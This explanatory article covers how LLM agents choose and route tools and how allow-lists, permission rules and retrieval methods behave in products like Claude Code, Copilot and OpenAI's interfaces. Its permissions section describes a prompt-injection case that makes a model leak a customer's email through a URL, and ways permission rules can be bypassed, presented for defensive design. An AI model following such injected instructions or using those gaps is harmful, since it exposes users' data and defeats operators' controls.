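A system can find tools missing from a fixed list by occasionally showing the agent tools from outside it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a catalog of 120 tools, of which Qwen2.5-7B could see only 16 at first. About half of later requests included a random sample of other tools. After 30 rounds of four requests, the fitted lists had four tools each and contained 41% of the tools their tasks required. The method discovered missing tools, but it left many tasks impossible for a long time.

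### Preferences among equivalent tools

Sometimes several services can do the same job, and the developer only has to decide which to try first. For example, a gateway may offer one web-search tool and send its calls to any of three search companies. Such gateways often try the services in a fixed order, moving to the next when one fails.

*Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) compared fixed choices with a router that learns from experience. The router scores each service by dividing the expected quality of its answer by 1 + *τ*/*L*, where *τ* is the service's current response time and *L* is a time limit set by the operator. A service that gives useless answers therefore scores close to zero, however fast it is.

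With three search services and simulated overloads, the router scored 0.594 on F1, a measure of answer accuracy from 0 to 1, and took 409 milliseconds on average. A fixed choice scored 0.558 and took 783 milliseconds. On a set of yes-or-no questions where the best source was also slow, the fixed choice was right 63% to 66% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% for the router. But the fixed choice answered within 1.5 seconds on only 70% of calls, while the router did so on 90%. Another router, which let speed make up for poor answers, was right only 41% to 46% of the time.

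A fixed order also depends on the operator choosing a good one. In a test with ten services, Chu and colleagues found that F1 varied by 0.605 depending on the order of priority. They also simulated a long outage of one search service. When the agent could switch services itself, a fixed choice scored 0.400 and the router scored 0.304. When it couldn't, the fixed choice scored 0.134 and the router scored 0.254. In a small live test where one service was clearly best, the fixed choice and the router performed about equally well.

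A model may favor some tools over others even if nobody ranks them. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested six models on groups of equivalent tools and found that their choices were far from even, sometimes favoring a particular tool and sometimes a particular position in the list. Rewording the instructions changed which tools the models favored but didn't remove the bias. The order in which a developer happens to list the tools can therefore act as a ranking.

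### When a fixed list is the better choice

A fixed list is a good choice when the catalog is small and stable and the tasks are predictable. If some tasks may need other tools, a wrong guess about which tools to list does less harm when the model can still call the others or open groups that contain them.

The median Arcade gateway is close to the estimated size, about 25 to 28 tools, at which a static list and search cost the same. That estimate, from Partee and colleagues, assumes a session with three user messages, eight tool calls per message and about one search per message. If the agent searched more than about 0.63 times per tool call, roughly five times the assumed rate, even a static list of 100 tools would be cheaper than search. In their measured runs with Codex, workflows with one search used a median of 28% less input than with 100 listed tools, while workflows with three searches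 used 32% more.

The break-even point also depends on the length of the tool definitions. Arcade's definitions average about 215 tokens, while those in Anthropic's 58-tool example average nearly 950. With definitions as long as Anthropic's, search would break even with fewer tools. The estimate covers only input tokens and assumes that the harness keeps large tool results out of the conversation.

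Keeping the list unchanged during a session also keeps the price of stored tool definitions lower. By June 2026, Copilot was loading tool definitions on demand, but GitHub's *Getting more from each token* still advised users to turn off tools they didn't need and avoid changing the tool configuration mid-session.

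## What does a developer's allow-list guarantee?

A fixed list meant to save tokens does little harm if the model can still reach the other tools. An allow-list, by contrast, is meant to keep an agent from using anything the developer hasn't approved. At most, it guarantees that the software enforcing it will refuse a call that matches none of its entries. Whether this prevents a harmful action depends on what the entries match and whether the agent has another way to do the same thing.

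### Servers, tools and commands

Suppose `search_issues`, `update_issue` and `delete_issue` in the running example all come from the issue tracker's MCP server. A list of approved servers allows all three tools or none, while a list of approved tools can leave out `delete_issue`. To limit the agent to its own team's issues, the developer needs a rule about the arguments of `update_issue`.

Companies can control which MCP servers their employees' coding agents run. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a Copilot setting, `allowedMcpServers`, that identifies servers by their web address, the command that starts them, or their name. Claude Code has a setting with the same name and the same kinds of entry. Copilot requires a server to pass every layer of policy that applies, whereas Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges allow-lists from all levels of settings,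 so a user can add a server that the company left out. A second setting makes Claude Code use only the company's list.

Claude Code's rules for tools and commands accept wildcards. `Bash(git log *)` approves only commands that show a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` approves everything the version-control program Git can do. `mcp__github__get_*` approves every tool on the `github` server whose name begins with `get_`, so the developer doesn't have to update the list when the server gains such a tool. But the rule also approves tools that nobody has reviewed, based only on their names.

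### Where the software applies the list

The software can apply an allow-list when it sends tool definitions to the model, when the model writes a call, or when the harness is about to run the call. OpenAI uses the name `allowed_tools` for settings that act at different points. With one, OpenAI imports only the listed tools when a developer connects an MCP server, so the model never receives the definitions of the others. OpenAI's *MCP connections* describes another, in its newer interface for running agents, that limits which tools an agent can both discover and call.

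The `allowed_tools` option under OpenAI's `tool_choice` setting leaves every tool definition in the input, so a developer can change the permitted tools between requests and still pay the lower price for cached definitions. For functions that run in the developer's own code, OpenAI's sample code raises an error if it doesn't recognize the function name. That check alone would not stop a call to an existing function that the developer had excluded from the request, so the code should also compare the name with the current list of permitted tools.

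Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents, checks each tool call just before executing it. It runs the developer's own scripts, called hooks, then checks deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and allow rules, in that order. If none of these determines whether the call is allowed, the SDK runs a function the developer has supplied to decide. Anthropic warns that a call approved at an earlier step never reaches this function, so any safety checks inside it don't run.

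The kit's own `allowed_tools` setting only approves tools in advance. If a developer lists just `Read` but chooses the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the agent can still run shell commands and edit files. Combining the list with `dontAsk` mode blocks any call that would otherwise trigger a prompt. Calls that never need approval, such as reading a file in the working directory, run even if the list omits them.

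The same approval setting can also have different effects in different harnesses. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes a Visual Studio Code policy that marks a tool as ineligible for automatic approval. In the editor's older Local harness, the user must approve every call to that tool. In the Copilot harness, the policy only removes the option to allow everything for the session, and other settings can still approve the tool's calls without asking the user.

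| Setting | What happens to an excluded tool or call |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: `allowed_tools` for an MCP server | The tool is hidden |
| OpenAI: `allowed_tools` under `tool_choice` | The tool is visible, but the model can't call it |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK: `allowed_tools` | The tool is visible, and a call may need approval or may simply run |
| Anthropic's Claude Code: deny rule for a whole tool | The tool is hidden |
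| Claude Code: deny rule for a command pattern | The tool is visible, but Claude Code blocks matching calls |
| Claude Code: ask rule | The tool is visible, and matching calls need approval |
| GitHub Copilot: server allow-list | The server doesn't run, so its tools are unavailable |
| Visual Studio Code: deselected tool | The agent doesn't receive the tool |

### Why Arcade checks twice

Arcade applies its allow-list before ranking and again at execution. When an agent describes a task, the gateway first filters the catalog to the eligible tools, then ranks them and returns the best five for each description. If it ranked first, forbidden tools could take some of the five places.

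When the agent tries to run a tool, the gateway checks again that the tool is in the eligible scope. It also checks that the user has agreed to let the agent use the service behind the tool. Partee and colleagues explain that if the user hasn't agreed, the model receives an authorization link instead of a result, and it can repeat the call once the user has approved.

The second check, at execution, matters because a model can name a tool that its search never returned, perhaps by guessing the name or copying it from a document. Without this check, the call could run, which was the flaw in the cluster-management server described earlier.

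Permissions can also change between the search and the call. In Claude Code, a user can add a rule against a tool mid-session, and Anthropic says it takes effect from the model's next tool call, even if the model has already seen the tool's definition. A system that only filtered search results couldn't withdraw a definition it had already sent.

Arcade's second check covers the tool and its service. If the list includes `send_email`, the check passes regardless of who will receive the message. The call runs under the user's own credentials, so the agent can't gain access the user lacks. Partee and colleagues measured ranking quality and session cost, not how often the second check refuses a call.

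### Identifying the right server

A name is a poor way to identify a server, because whoever configures the server can choose the name. Anthropic warns that an allow-list entry based on a name is "not a security control", since a user can call any server `github`. Microsoft notes that matching a name doesn't verify the server's command, address or publisher.

GitHub's first server restrictions had this weakness. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) introduced a way to limit developers to the servers in their company's registry, a catalog of servers they can install. For servers on a developer's own machine, the software checked only their IDs, and GitHub promised stricter matching the following month. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* still lists this limitation and adds that users can bypass the restriction by editing configuration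 files. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* now recommends the newer managed settings, which can match addresses and commands.

Matching commands is more reliable but still leaves gaps. Claude Code compares a server's command and arguments but not its environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. Some of these variables change what code the program loads. Anthropic's remedy is for the company to define the server itself, including its variables. The coding agent Amp is stricter and blocks any server whose configuration sets variables that change what code loads, according to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*.

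Exact matching can also exclude an approved server over a trivial difference. In Claude Code, an entry for the command `npx -y server` doesn't match `npx server`, or `npx -y server` with one more option at the end.

### When an approved tool changes

An approval is reliable only if the tool still does what it did when somebody reviewed it. OpenAI warns that MCP servers may change their tools' behavior unexpectedly. An allow-list may not detect this. For example, Amp approves local servers by package name, and every version of an approved package matches, so an update can replace the reviewed code without a new approval.

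For a local server, a developer can pin the version. Claude Code compares every argument in the command, so an entry that includes a version number permits only that version. The consultancy Xebia describes another tool for this purpose, Microsoft's Agent Package Manager, which keeps a lock file and a list of the project's packages and MCP servers with the project's code. Lock files normally record exact versions, so that everyone on a project installs the same ones. Pinning works less well for a remote server, because its operator can replace the code without changing the address.

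A client can at least detect changes to a remote tool's definition. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the approved text, and refuses the tool if the current definition has a different hash. Storing the whole approved definition also works. According to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, ChatGPT uses a frozen snapshot of an approved app's tools. A new description, which might contain misleading instructions, therefore doesn't reach the model until somebody has reviewed it.

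Neither method prevents changes to the code behind the definition. The operator of an email server could start copying every message to a third party without changing the definition of `send_email`. For this kind of risk, OpenAI advises developers to prefer servers run by the service provider itself, and to log and review the data sent to them.

Snapshots also delay harmless changes. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reported changing one tool description in a published plugin, but ChatGPT still used the old one, even after the plugin was reinstalled. The fix was to submit a new version for review. When a company has approved an app for its staff, an incompatible change can cause errors until an administrator reviews and republishes the app. The reply to Shay-NoodleSeed says that ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when an app needs this review.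 OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says, though, that administrators can refresh a server's tool list without recreating the app.

### When the arguments decide the harm

Even a tool that only reads data can cause harm with the wrong arguments. In an example from OpenAI, a web page contains instructions for the model to look up a customer in a company's records and put the customer's email address into a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the address. An allow-list that includes both the lookup tool and the web tool would not prevent this.

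OpenAI recommends splitting such work into two requests. The first has only web search and collects the public facts. The second receives those facts and has only the tool for searching customer records. Each request has a shorter allow-list, and neither has both private data and a way to send it to the web.

Other remedies check a tool's arguments. A deny rule in Claude Code can block a tool when one of its parameters has a particular value. But the rule doesn't match if the model omits the parameter, so the developer also has to consider what the tool does by default.

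Shell commands are harder to check because the same action can take many forms. Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". In one of its examples, a rule meant to let the agent download from GitHub with the program `curl` matches addresses beginning with `http://github.com/` but not `https://github.com/`, so it fails to approve legitimate downloads.

A pattern can also approve too much. `devbox run` executes whatever command follows it, so a rule that approves everything beginning with `devbox run` would also approve a command that deletes files. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command.

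To limit web access, Anthropic suggests blocking the shell's download programs and using the web-fetching tool with a list of approved domains. A developer can also write a hook that inspects each command in full before it runs. However, Microsoft notes that Copilot lets a call proceed if the hook checking it takes too long.

### Other routes to the same action

An allow-list restricts an action only if it covers every way of performing that action. If a developer denies Claude Code access to a file of passwords, Claude Code applies the rule to its file tools and to the shell commands it recognizes as reading files, but not to a Python script that opens the file. A rule against `git push`, which uploads code, blocks the usual form of the command but not every other way of writing it. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

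The remedy is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. These limits apply however the command is worded, so they also restrict the Python script. An agent with an unrestricted shell needs a sandbox even if it has very few other tools.

Server lists can also miss some ways of reaching a server. In Claude Code, an entry that blocks `https://staging.example.com/*` covers only the standard port, the numbered channel that web traffic normally uses, so a server at the same address on port 8443 can still load. To block the whole machine, an administrator has to write an entry that covers every port and both secure and insecure connections.

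The agent may also run in software that doesn't enforce the list. GitHub says its server lists apply in the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line program and Visual Studio Code. But Visual Studio Code can also run the Claude and Codex harnesses, which can't enforce Copilot's managed settings. The editor disables both by default when a company uses those settings. An administrator can permit them, but Microsoft warns that their sessions run without Copilot's managed controls on permissions, sandboxes and MCP servers. Microsoft advises administrators to test the policy by attempting a harmless operation it should block, in the same harness their developers will use.

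### When the list falls behind

An allow-list blocks a new tool until somebody approves it, even if the tool is safe and a task needs it. Monthly updates would be too slow for a catalog like Arcade's, which can change daily.

Users may not realize that a tool is missing because of a policy. If a company uses Claude Code's managed configuration to turn off MCP, the servers that users had set up stop loading in their next session. Anthropic notes that users get no warning that policy is the reason, so they could waste time trying to repair a server that works.

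A list can also block legitimate work, or let unapproved servers run, when the software can't fetch it. If a machine can't reach the company's registry, Amp blocks every MCP server that the machine would start. Visual Studio Code keeps using the last registry policy it received, but if its first attempt to fetch one fails, it applies no registry restrictions. Microsoft recommends a separate policy on the device for restrictions that must always apply.

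Some products let users respond to these obstacles by approving calls one at a time or saving an approval so that the prompt doesn't return. In Claude Code, someone who permanently approves `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests, creates a rule that applies to all later sessions in the same repository. Users therefore add to the allow-list as they work, at moments when they want to get on with something else.

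*How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a guide on the website Fast.io, attributes to Anthropic a finding that developers approve 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that requiring approval for a tool blocks far fewer calls than denying the tool outright. It doesn't prove that developers are careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

Some users can get around the allow-list. GitHub acknowledges that they can bypass its registry method by editing configuration files. A company can prevent some workarounds by locking its settings. For example, Claude Code lets administrators disable the mode that skips permission prompts.

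Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses everything that would otherwise need approval. *Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post, explains that the mode also denies the tool an agent uses to ask its user a question, so an agent that needs an answer may leave its work unfinished.

Companies can shorten the wait for new tools by letting more people approve them. For example, GitHub lets a company mark its server lists as overridable, so that individual teams can define their own. The company then has to rely on those teams to review new servers properly.

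## How do routers shortlist tools for a task?

An allow-list can leave an agent with hundreds of permitted tools, and a router then picks the few the model sees for each task. Most routers compare the text of the request with the tool definitions. Others sort the tools into groups, let the model search for what it needs, or work out which tool has to come next.

### Matching words

BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores each tool by the words it shares with the request. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from an estimate of how likely a text is to be relevant. For a tool whose definition is the text *D*, the score is

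score(*D*) = Σ IDF(*q*) × *f*(*q*, *D*) × (*k*₁ + 1) / [*f*(*q*, *D*) + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*D*| / avg)],

with one term for each word *q* in the request. Here *f*(*q*, *D*) is the number of times the word appears in the definition, |*D*| is the definition's length in words, and avg is the average length across the catalog. The constants *k*₁ and *b* are often about 1.5 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare a word is. If *n* of the *N* tools contain it,

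IDF(*q*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)).

Rare words count for more than common ones. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a match in a long definition counts for less than a match in a short one.

In the running example, the user wants the agent to find the issue about the login page freezing, raise its priority to urgent, and email the person who reported it. Suppose the router scores each tool's name and one-line description, ignores words like "the", and treats "issue" and "issues" as the same word. Only "issue" and "email" in the request match any tool definition. "Issue" appears in three of the seven definitions, so its IDF is 0.83, while "email" appears in one, so its IDF is 1.67. The scores are 1.88 for `send_email`, 1.20 for both `update_issue` and `delete_issue`, 1.07 for `search_issues`, and zero for the rest.

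A shortlist of three would leave out `search_issues`, the tool the agent needs first, because its description is slightly longer than the others and the user wrote "find" where the developer wrote "search". BM25 also can't separate the edit tool from the delete tool, because nothing in the formula connects raising a priority with editing. BM25 works best when users and developers choose the same words, so Anthropic advises developers to include users' likely words in tool descriptions.

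### Matching meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The router computes a vector for every tool in advance, computes another for the request, and ranks the tools by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Copilot uses this method in Visual Studio Code. Caldwell and U say in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) that it matches a request like "find all references to this symbol" to the right tool even if the tool's name and description share no words with the request.

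*ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with embedding models on ToolBench. For requests that needed a single tool, BM25 ranked a relevant entry first 27% of the time, compared with 51% for a general embedding model and 76% for one built for tool retrieval. On the hardest group of multi-tool requests, BM25 fell to 10% and the general model to 18%.

Embedding search relies on tools with similar descriptions doing similar things, but often they don't. `search_issues` and `search_tickets` have similar descriptions but search different records. Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolSearcher* that such tools are more common in large collections, which also contain tools that do the same job but require different inputs. Embeddings can also miss tools when a request has several parts. The running example becomes a single vector, and because most of its text is about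 an issue, `send_email` may rank low.

Both methods also need accurate descriptions. Anthropic contrasts `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists what the tool can search by and what it returns, with `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query". The second tool might work just as well, but its description gives a router little text to match.

### Combining the rankings

Word matching is good at exact names and embeddings are good at paraphrases, so many routers use both. They can't simply add the scores, because a BM25 score can be much larger than a cosine, which never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this by using only each tool's position in the two rankings. The method gives a tool 1/(*k* + rank) for each ranking and adds the results, as PyTerrier's *Result Fusion* explains. The usual value of *k* is 60, which ZeroEntropy's *Reciprocal Rank Fusion* traces to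 the paper that introduced the method.

Suppose the catalog in the running example has several hundred more tools. BM25 ranks `send_email` first, but the embedding model ranks it eighth. Both rank `update_issue` third.

| Tool | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Calculation | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `update_issue` | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 | 0.0317 |
| `send_email` | 1 | 8 | 1/61 + 1/68 | 0.0311 |

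`update_issue` gets the highest combined score although neither method ranked it first. With *k* = 60, first place adds barely more to a tool's score than third, so two good positions outscore one excellent position and one mediocre one. With *k* at 3 or lower, `send_email` would score highest. Setting *k* to 60 therefore favors tools that both methods rank fairly high, which is a disadvantage when only one method ranks the right tool high.

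*Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) found that fusion consistently beat every individual ranking it combined. But those rankings were of documents, which are much longer and more varied than tool definitions.

### Reading the task and the tool together

An embedding model processes the request and the tool separately, so it can't check one against the other. A cross-encoder processes both as a single input and scores the pair. For the request "raise its priority", it could score a tool that edits an issue higher than one that permanently removes it.

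A cross-encoder has to run once for every tool it scores, so routers first use a faster method to find a few dozen candidates and then use the cross-encoder to reorder them. The cross-encoder can't restore a tool that the first method missed.

Reranking can improve shortlists on average but make them worse for some kinds of tools. Partee and colleagues quote published results on ToolRet, a public benchmark with more than 43,000 tools. The embedding model NV-Embed-v1 put 41.8% of the needed tools in the top ten on average, and reranking raised this to 44.5%. For code functions, however, reranking lowered the share from 40.5% to 38.2%.

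### Opening groups of tools

A router can also organize the catalog into groups and let the model open the ones it needs. GitHub (2025) introduced this in Copilot as an experiment in August 2025, and used it only when the number of tools exceeded a threshold. GitHub calls each group a "virtual tool" and compares it to a directory. The model sees each group's name and summary, and opening a group makes the tools inside available to the model.

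At first GitHub had a language model sort the tools into groups. This was slow and expensive, sometimes produced too many groups, and occasionally left tools out. GitHub then switched to grouping tools whose embeddings have high cosine similarity. A language model still writes each group's summary, and Copilot stores the results for reuse.

To keep the model from opening the wrong groups, GitHub added a step that first compares the request with the vectors of all the tools and groups. The best matches go straight into the model's input, even from a closed group. In the preview version of Visual Studio Code, which used the new method, 72% of tool calls went to tools that Copilot had already brought out of their groups, compared with 19% in the stable version, which used the old method.

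Grouping depends on a summary that tells the model enough about the tools in each group. *Virtual Tool Grouping Fix*, from the Visual Studio Code extension ABAP FS, reports that Copilot often failed to discover the groups, which left all 39 of the extension's tools unused. The extension now offers to turn grouping off. The report describes one developer's experience and gives no measured failure rate. A group can also bring in tools the task doesn't need. For example, `delete_issue` would probably share a group with `search_issues` and `update_issue`, so opening the group would show the model all three.

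Visual Studio Code now lists the grouping threshold as a setting of its older Local harness, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. Tool search still uses Copilot's embeddings.

### Letting the model search

With tool search, the model decides when it needs another tool and writes a query to find it. Developers mark tools as deferred, which keeps their full definitions out of the model's input until a search finds them. Providers differ in how much the model can see about deferred tools before it searches.

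| System | What the model sees at first | What a search adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The search tool and any tools not deferred | Up to five full definitions by default |
| OpenAI, single functions | Each function's name and description | The argument schemas of the functions it loads |
| OpenAI, groups or MCP servers | Each group's name and description | Full definitions of the functions it loads from a group |
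| Copilot's command-line program | Built-in tools and a rough idea of the others | The closest matches |
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code, with Claude | Tools for files, the terminal and workspace search | The best matches by embedding |

Anthropic offers two kinds of tool search. In one, the model writes a text pattern, and in the other it writes a plain-language query and BM25 ranks the tools against it. Both search the names and descriptions of tools and their arguments. A pattern that matches "issue" would find `search_issues`, `update_issue` and `delete_issue`. The model can request more than five results, and a search that matches nothing returns an empty list.

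The names of deferred tools aren't in a Claude model's context, so the model needs some other cue to search for one. Anthropic suggests listing the available categories in the system message, for example by telling the model that it can search for tools to work with Slack or GitHub. It also recommends not deferring the three to five most-used tools.

OpenAI gives its models more information about deferred tools, which uses more tokens. Deferring a single function hides little except its argument schema, so OpenAI recommends grouping functions into "namespaces" of fewer than ten each. Either OpenAI or the developer's application can run the search. An application can return tools that weren't in the original request, and OpenAI warns developers to check these definitions and load only trusted ones.

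Copilot's command-line program uses search only when there are more than about 30 tools, because GitHub found that the savings below that number were too small to justify it. Tools that a developer names in a custom agent's configuration load immediately unless the developer chooses otherwise.

In all these products, a tool the model has found stays available for the rest of the conversation. The model doesn't have to search for it again, but the list of visible tools grows. If the model's first search finds `delete_issue`, that tool will still be available when the agent is writing its email.

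Even when a model supports tool search, its harness has to use it. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI*, noted in March that OpenAI's command-line coding agent still loaded every MCP definition at the start, although GPT-5.4 supported tool search.

### Arcade's pipeline

Arcade's gateway combines most of these methods. An agent receives three main tools: `ListApps` reports which applications the user has connected, `SelectTools` finds tools, and `UseTool` runs them. With one more tool for authorization, their definitions take up 993 tokens, about 1,800 times fewer than those of the whole catalog. In the running example, the process would go as follows:

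1. The agent calls `SelectTools` with three descriptions: find an issue, change an issue's priority, and send an email.
2. The gateway removes every tool outside the eligible scope.
3. For each description, the gateway ranks the remaining tools with BM25 and with embeddings, and combines the results.
4. A cross-encoder reorders the leading candidates.
5. The gateway returns the five best definitions for each description, with their full argument schemas.
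6. The agent calls `UseTool` with the name of a tool and its arguments. The gateway checks permissions again and runs the tool.

Arcade trained both its embedding model and its cross-encoder on examples of tasks and the tools that accomplish them. The cross-encoder runs only when the top candidates have similar scores, but that happens on more than 99.9% of requests. According to Partee and colleagues, PayPal's gateway also combines BM25 with embeddings to search more than 2,000 tools.

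When the agent describes each part of a three-part request separately, each part gets its own ranking, so a single vector no longer has to represent the whole request. But the agent then has to divide the task correctly. If it doesn't ask for a tool that sends email, even a perfect ranking won't return one. Partee and colleagues traced only one of the misses in their Codex sessions to the ranking itself.

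### Delay, caching and repeated searches

Arcade's ranking service takes a median of 131 milliseconds, about half of it for the cross-encoder. A whole `SelectTools` call takes about 1.4 seconds, and the model then needs another turn to use the result.

The effect on cost depends on prompt caching, which discounts text that an agent resends. The discount covers only the beginning of a request, up to the first difference from an earlier one. Tool definitions come first in Claude's input, before the system message and the conversation. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains that changing any tool definition invalidates the entire cache.

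A router that replaces the list at every step can therefore cost more than a long list that never changes. Suppose a conversation has reached 40,000 tokens and the full tool list adds another 20,000. If all 60,000 tokens are cached and billed at a tenth of the full price, resending them costs as much as 6,000 uncached tokens. If a router swaps in a new list of 1,000 tokens, the provider must process all 41,000 tokens at full price, which costs nearly seven times as much.

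Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this by adding the tool definitions a search finds to the end of the input, so the beginning stays the same. But with OpenAI's search, removing a tool later breaks the cache from the point where the tool was loaded.

Measurements from Copilot suggest that tool search doesn't have to slow an agent down. In a four-day experiment, it reduced median tokens per turn by 9.8% with GPT-5.4 and 8.6% with GPT-5.5, and turns finished about 5% sooner with both. With Anthropic's models, the median user's total tokens fell by 18%. For those models, Caldwell and U then moved the search from Anthropic's servers to the user's machine and changed it to use embeddings. The median turn with Claude Opus 4.6 finished another 2% sooner, and the user error rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 4%. Medians can hide delays in turns that needed several searches.

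Repeated searches can cancel the savings. In Arcade's Codex sessions, workflows with four or more searches used 44% more input than with the static list. Requesting all the needed tools in one search helps, and both `SelectTools` and OpenAI's search allow it.

An agent can ask for all the tools it needs at once only if the user's request shows what it will need later. In the running example, the tracker might store the reporter's username but no email address. The agent would then need a staff directory, which neither the user nor the agent had a reason to mention at the start.

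### Choosing again after each step

A router can rank tools again as the task proceeds, using both the original request and what the agent has done so far. For example, if `search_issues` returns a username without an address, a directory tool becomes a much better match. Some routers also use records of past tasks. If agents have usually called `update_issue` soon after `search_issues`, the router can move `update_issue` up the list as soon as the search finishes. These records help less when a task doesn't follow a familiar sequence.

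Replacing the tool list each time would invalidate the cache, but a harness can avoid this by adding tools without removing the old ones. OpenAI's interface, for example, lets a developer insert tool definitions at a chosen point in the conversation.

Dai and colleagues trained models to search better over several turns. Their method, ToolSearcher, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful actions more likely. Each search returns five tools, and the model has up to eight turns. It attempts every training task five times. A search earns credit if it finds a needed tool for the first time in that attempt, and the credit is larger if few of the other attempts found the same tool:

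credit = (1 − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the share of attempts that found the tool and *s* is the standard deviation of the five results, each 1 or 0. If only one attempt finds `send_email`, its search earns (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2. If four attempts find it, each search earns (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5, and if all five do, none earns anything. The model's final choice of tools earns credit only if its searches found every needed tool, which discourages guessing.

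For the first 30% of the training data, Dai and colleagues restricted searches to one category of tools, such as finance or sports. The model therefore had to practice telling similar tools apart before it searched all 16,000.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B chose exactly the right tools for 27.8% of test requests, up from 4.6%. Nearly all of this improvement came from better choices among the tools it found. Before training, its searches found 72% of the needed tools, but it selected only 11% of them. Afterwards, it found 68% and selected 51%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose exactly the right tools for 33.6% and 36.9% of requests without this training, so the training may be mainly useful for letting a small, cheap model do the searching.

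When Dai and colleagues removed the credit for individual searches, the model searched about two times per task instead of four and found only 46% of the needed tools. The training carried over to a different set of 457 functions from everyday apps. An agent running gpt-5-mini completed 33.4% of tasks there when the trained model chose its tools, compared with 13.3% when the untrained model did.

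### Working backward from the goal

A tool can match a request perfectly and still be useless at the current step. The agent can't use `update_issue` until it has an issue identifier. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, propose causal minimal tool filtering, which ignores the wording of the request and looks at what each tool needs and produces. Each tool has a contract that lists both. In the running example, the contracts might look like this:

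| Tool | Requires | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | Issue description | Issue identifier, reporter's address |
| `update_issue` | Issue identifier, new priority | Updated issue |
| `delete_issue` | Issue identifier | Deleted issue |
| `send_email` | Reporter's address | Sent email |

The filter starts with what the agent knows, here the issue's description and the new priority, and with the goal, an updated issue and a sent email. It then searches for the shortest route between them:

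1. If the agent already has everything in the goal, stop.
2. Find every tool whose requirements the agent can meet, and work out what the agent would have after using each one.
3. Repeat this from each new situation, trying shorter sequences before longer ones and skipping situations already examined.
4. When a sequence reaches the goal, show the model only the first tool in it.
5. After the tool runs, start again with the updated information.

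At first the filter offers the model only `search_issues`. It never offers `delete_issue`, because a deleted issue isn't part of the goal. After the search, the agent can edit the issue and then send the email, or do the reverse, and both routes are equally short. Babu and Iyer break such ties with a fixed rule, so the filter could offer `send_email` first. If the email should confirm the change, the developer would have to require an updated issue before any email is sent, which would interfere with every other email.

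Babu and Iyer tested the method on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a catalog of 100 invented tools. The models were Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Pro Preview, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Tools the model sees | Average number per step | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 4,407 |
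| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 5,039 |
| Every tool that could run now | 5.7 | 65% | 4,354 |
| The whole shortest route | 1.9 | 99% | 2,555 |
| The next tool on the route | 1 | 99% | 2,405 |

Showing an agent only the tools that could run did worse than showing it all 100, even though the shorter list always included the right next tool. Babu and Iyer attribute this to tools that can run but don't advance the task. The full list also contained those tools, so their presence doesn't explain why the shorter list did worse.

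The 99% is due as much to the test's design as to the method. The researchers wrote accurate contracts, gave the filter the correct goal, and simulated tools that returned predictable results. Given one correct tool, a model could get little wrong except the arguments. The gain also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 48% to 94%, but Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 already completed every task with the full list.

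The 90% reduction in tokens may not cut the cost by as much. The full list never changes, so a provider could cache it. If nearly all of its 24,569 tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill would be about the same as for 2,405 uncached tokens. Changing the list at each step also costs most when the model has to reread a growing conversation, which the test didn't require.

Outside a test, somebody has to write the contracts and keep them correct. `shell` can't have a useful contract because its output depends on the command. The filter also needs a definite goal. Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, point out that a request like "handle my appointment" could have several possible goals, and the filter might lead the agent to the wrong one. They add a step that infers the goal before filtering starts. If a tool fails, an agent that can see only that tool has no alternative, so Babu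 and Iyer suggest adding a few fallback tools when something goes wrong.

### Building the catalog into the model

In generative selection, developers train the model to choose a tool by writing a special token that stands for it, just as it writes a word, so they don't need a separate router. With one token per tool, ToolBench's nearly 47,000 tools would add more than a third to the vocabulary of a model like Llama 3 8B. ToolWeaver, developed by Fang and colleagues, instead gives each tool a short sequence of codes. For example, two positions with 217 possible codes each could distinguish 47,089 tools with only 434 new tokens. Tools that agents often use together tend to share codes, which helps the model learn to combine them.

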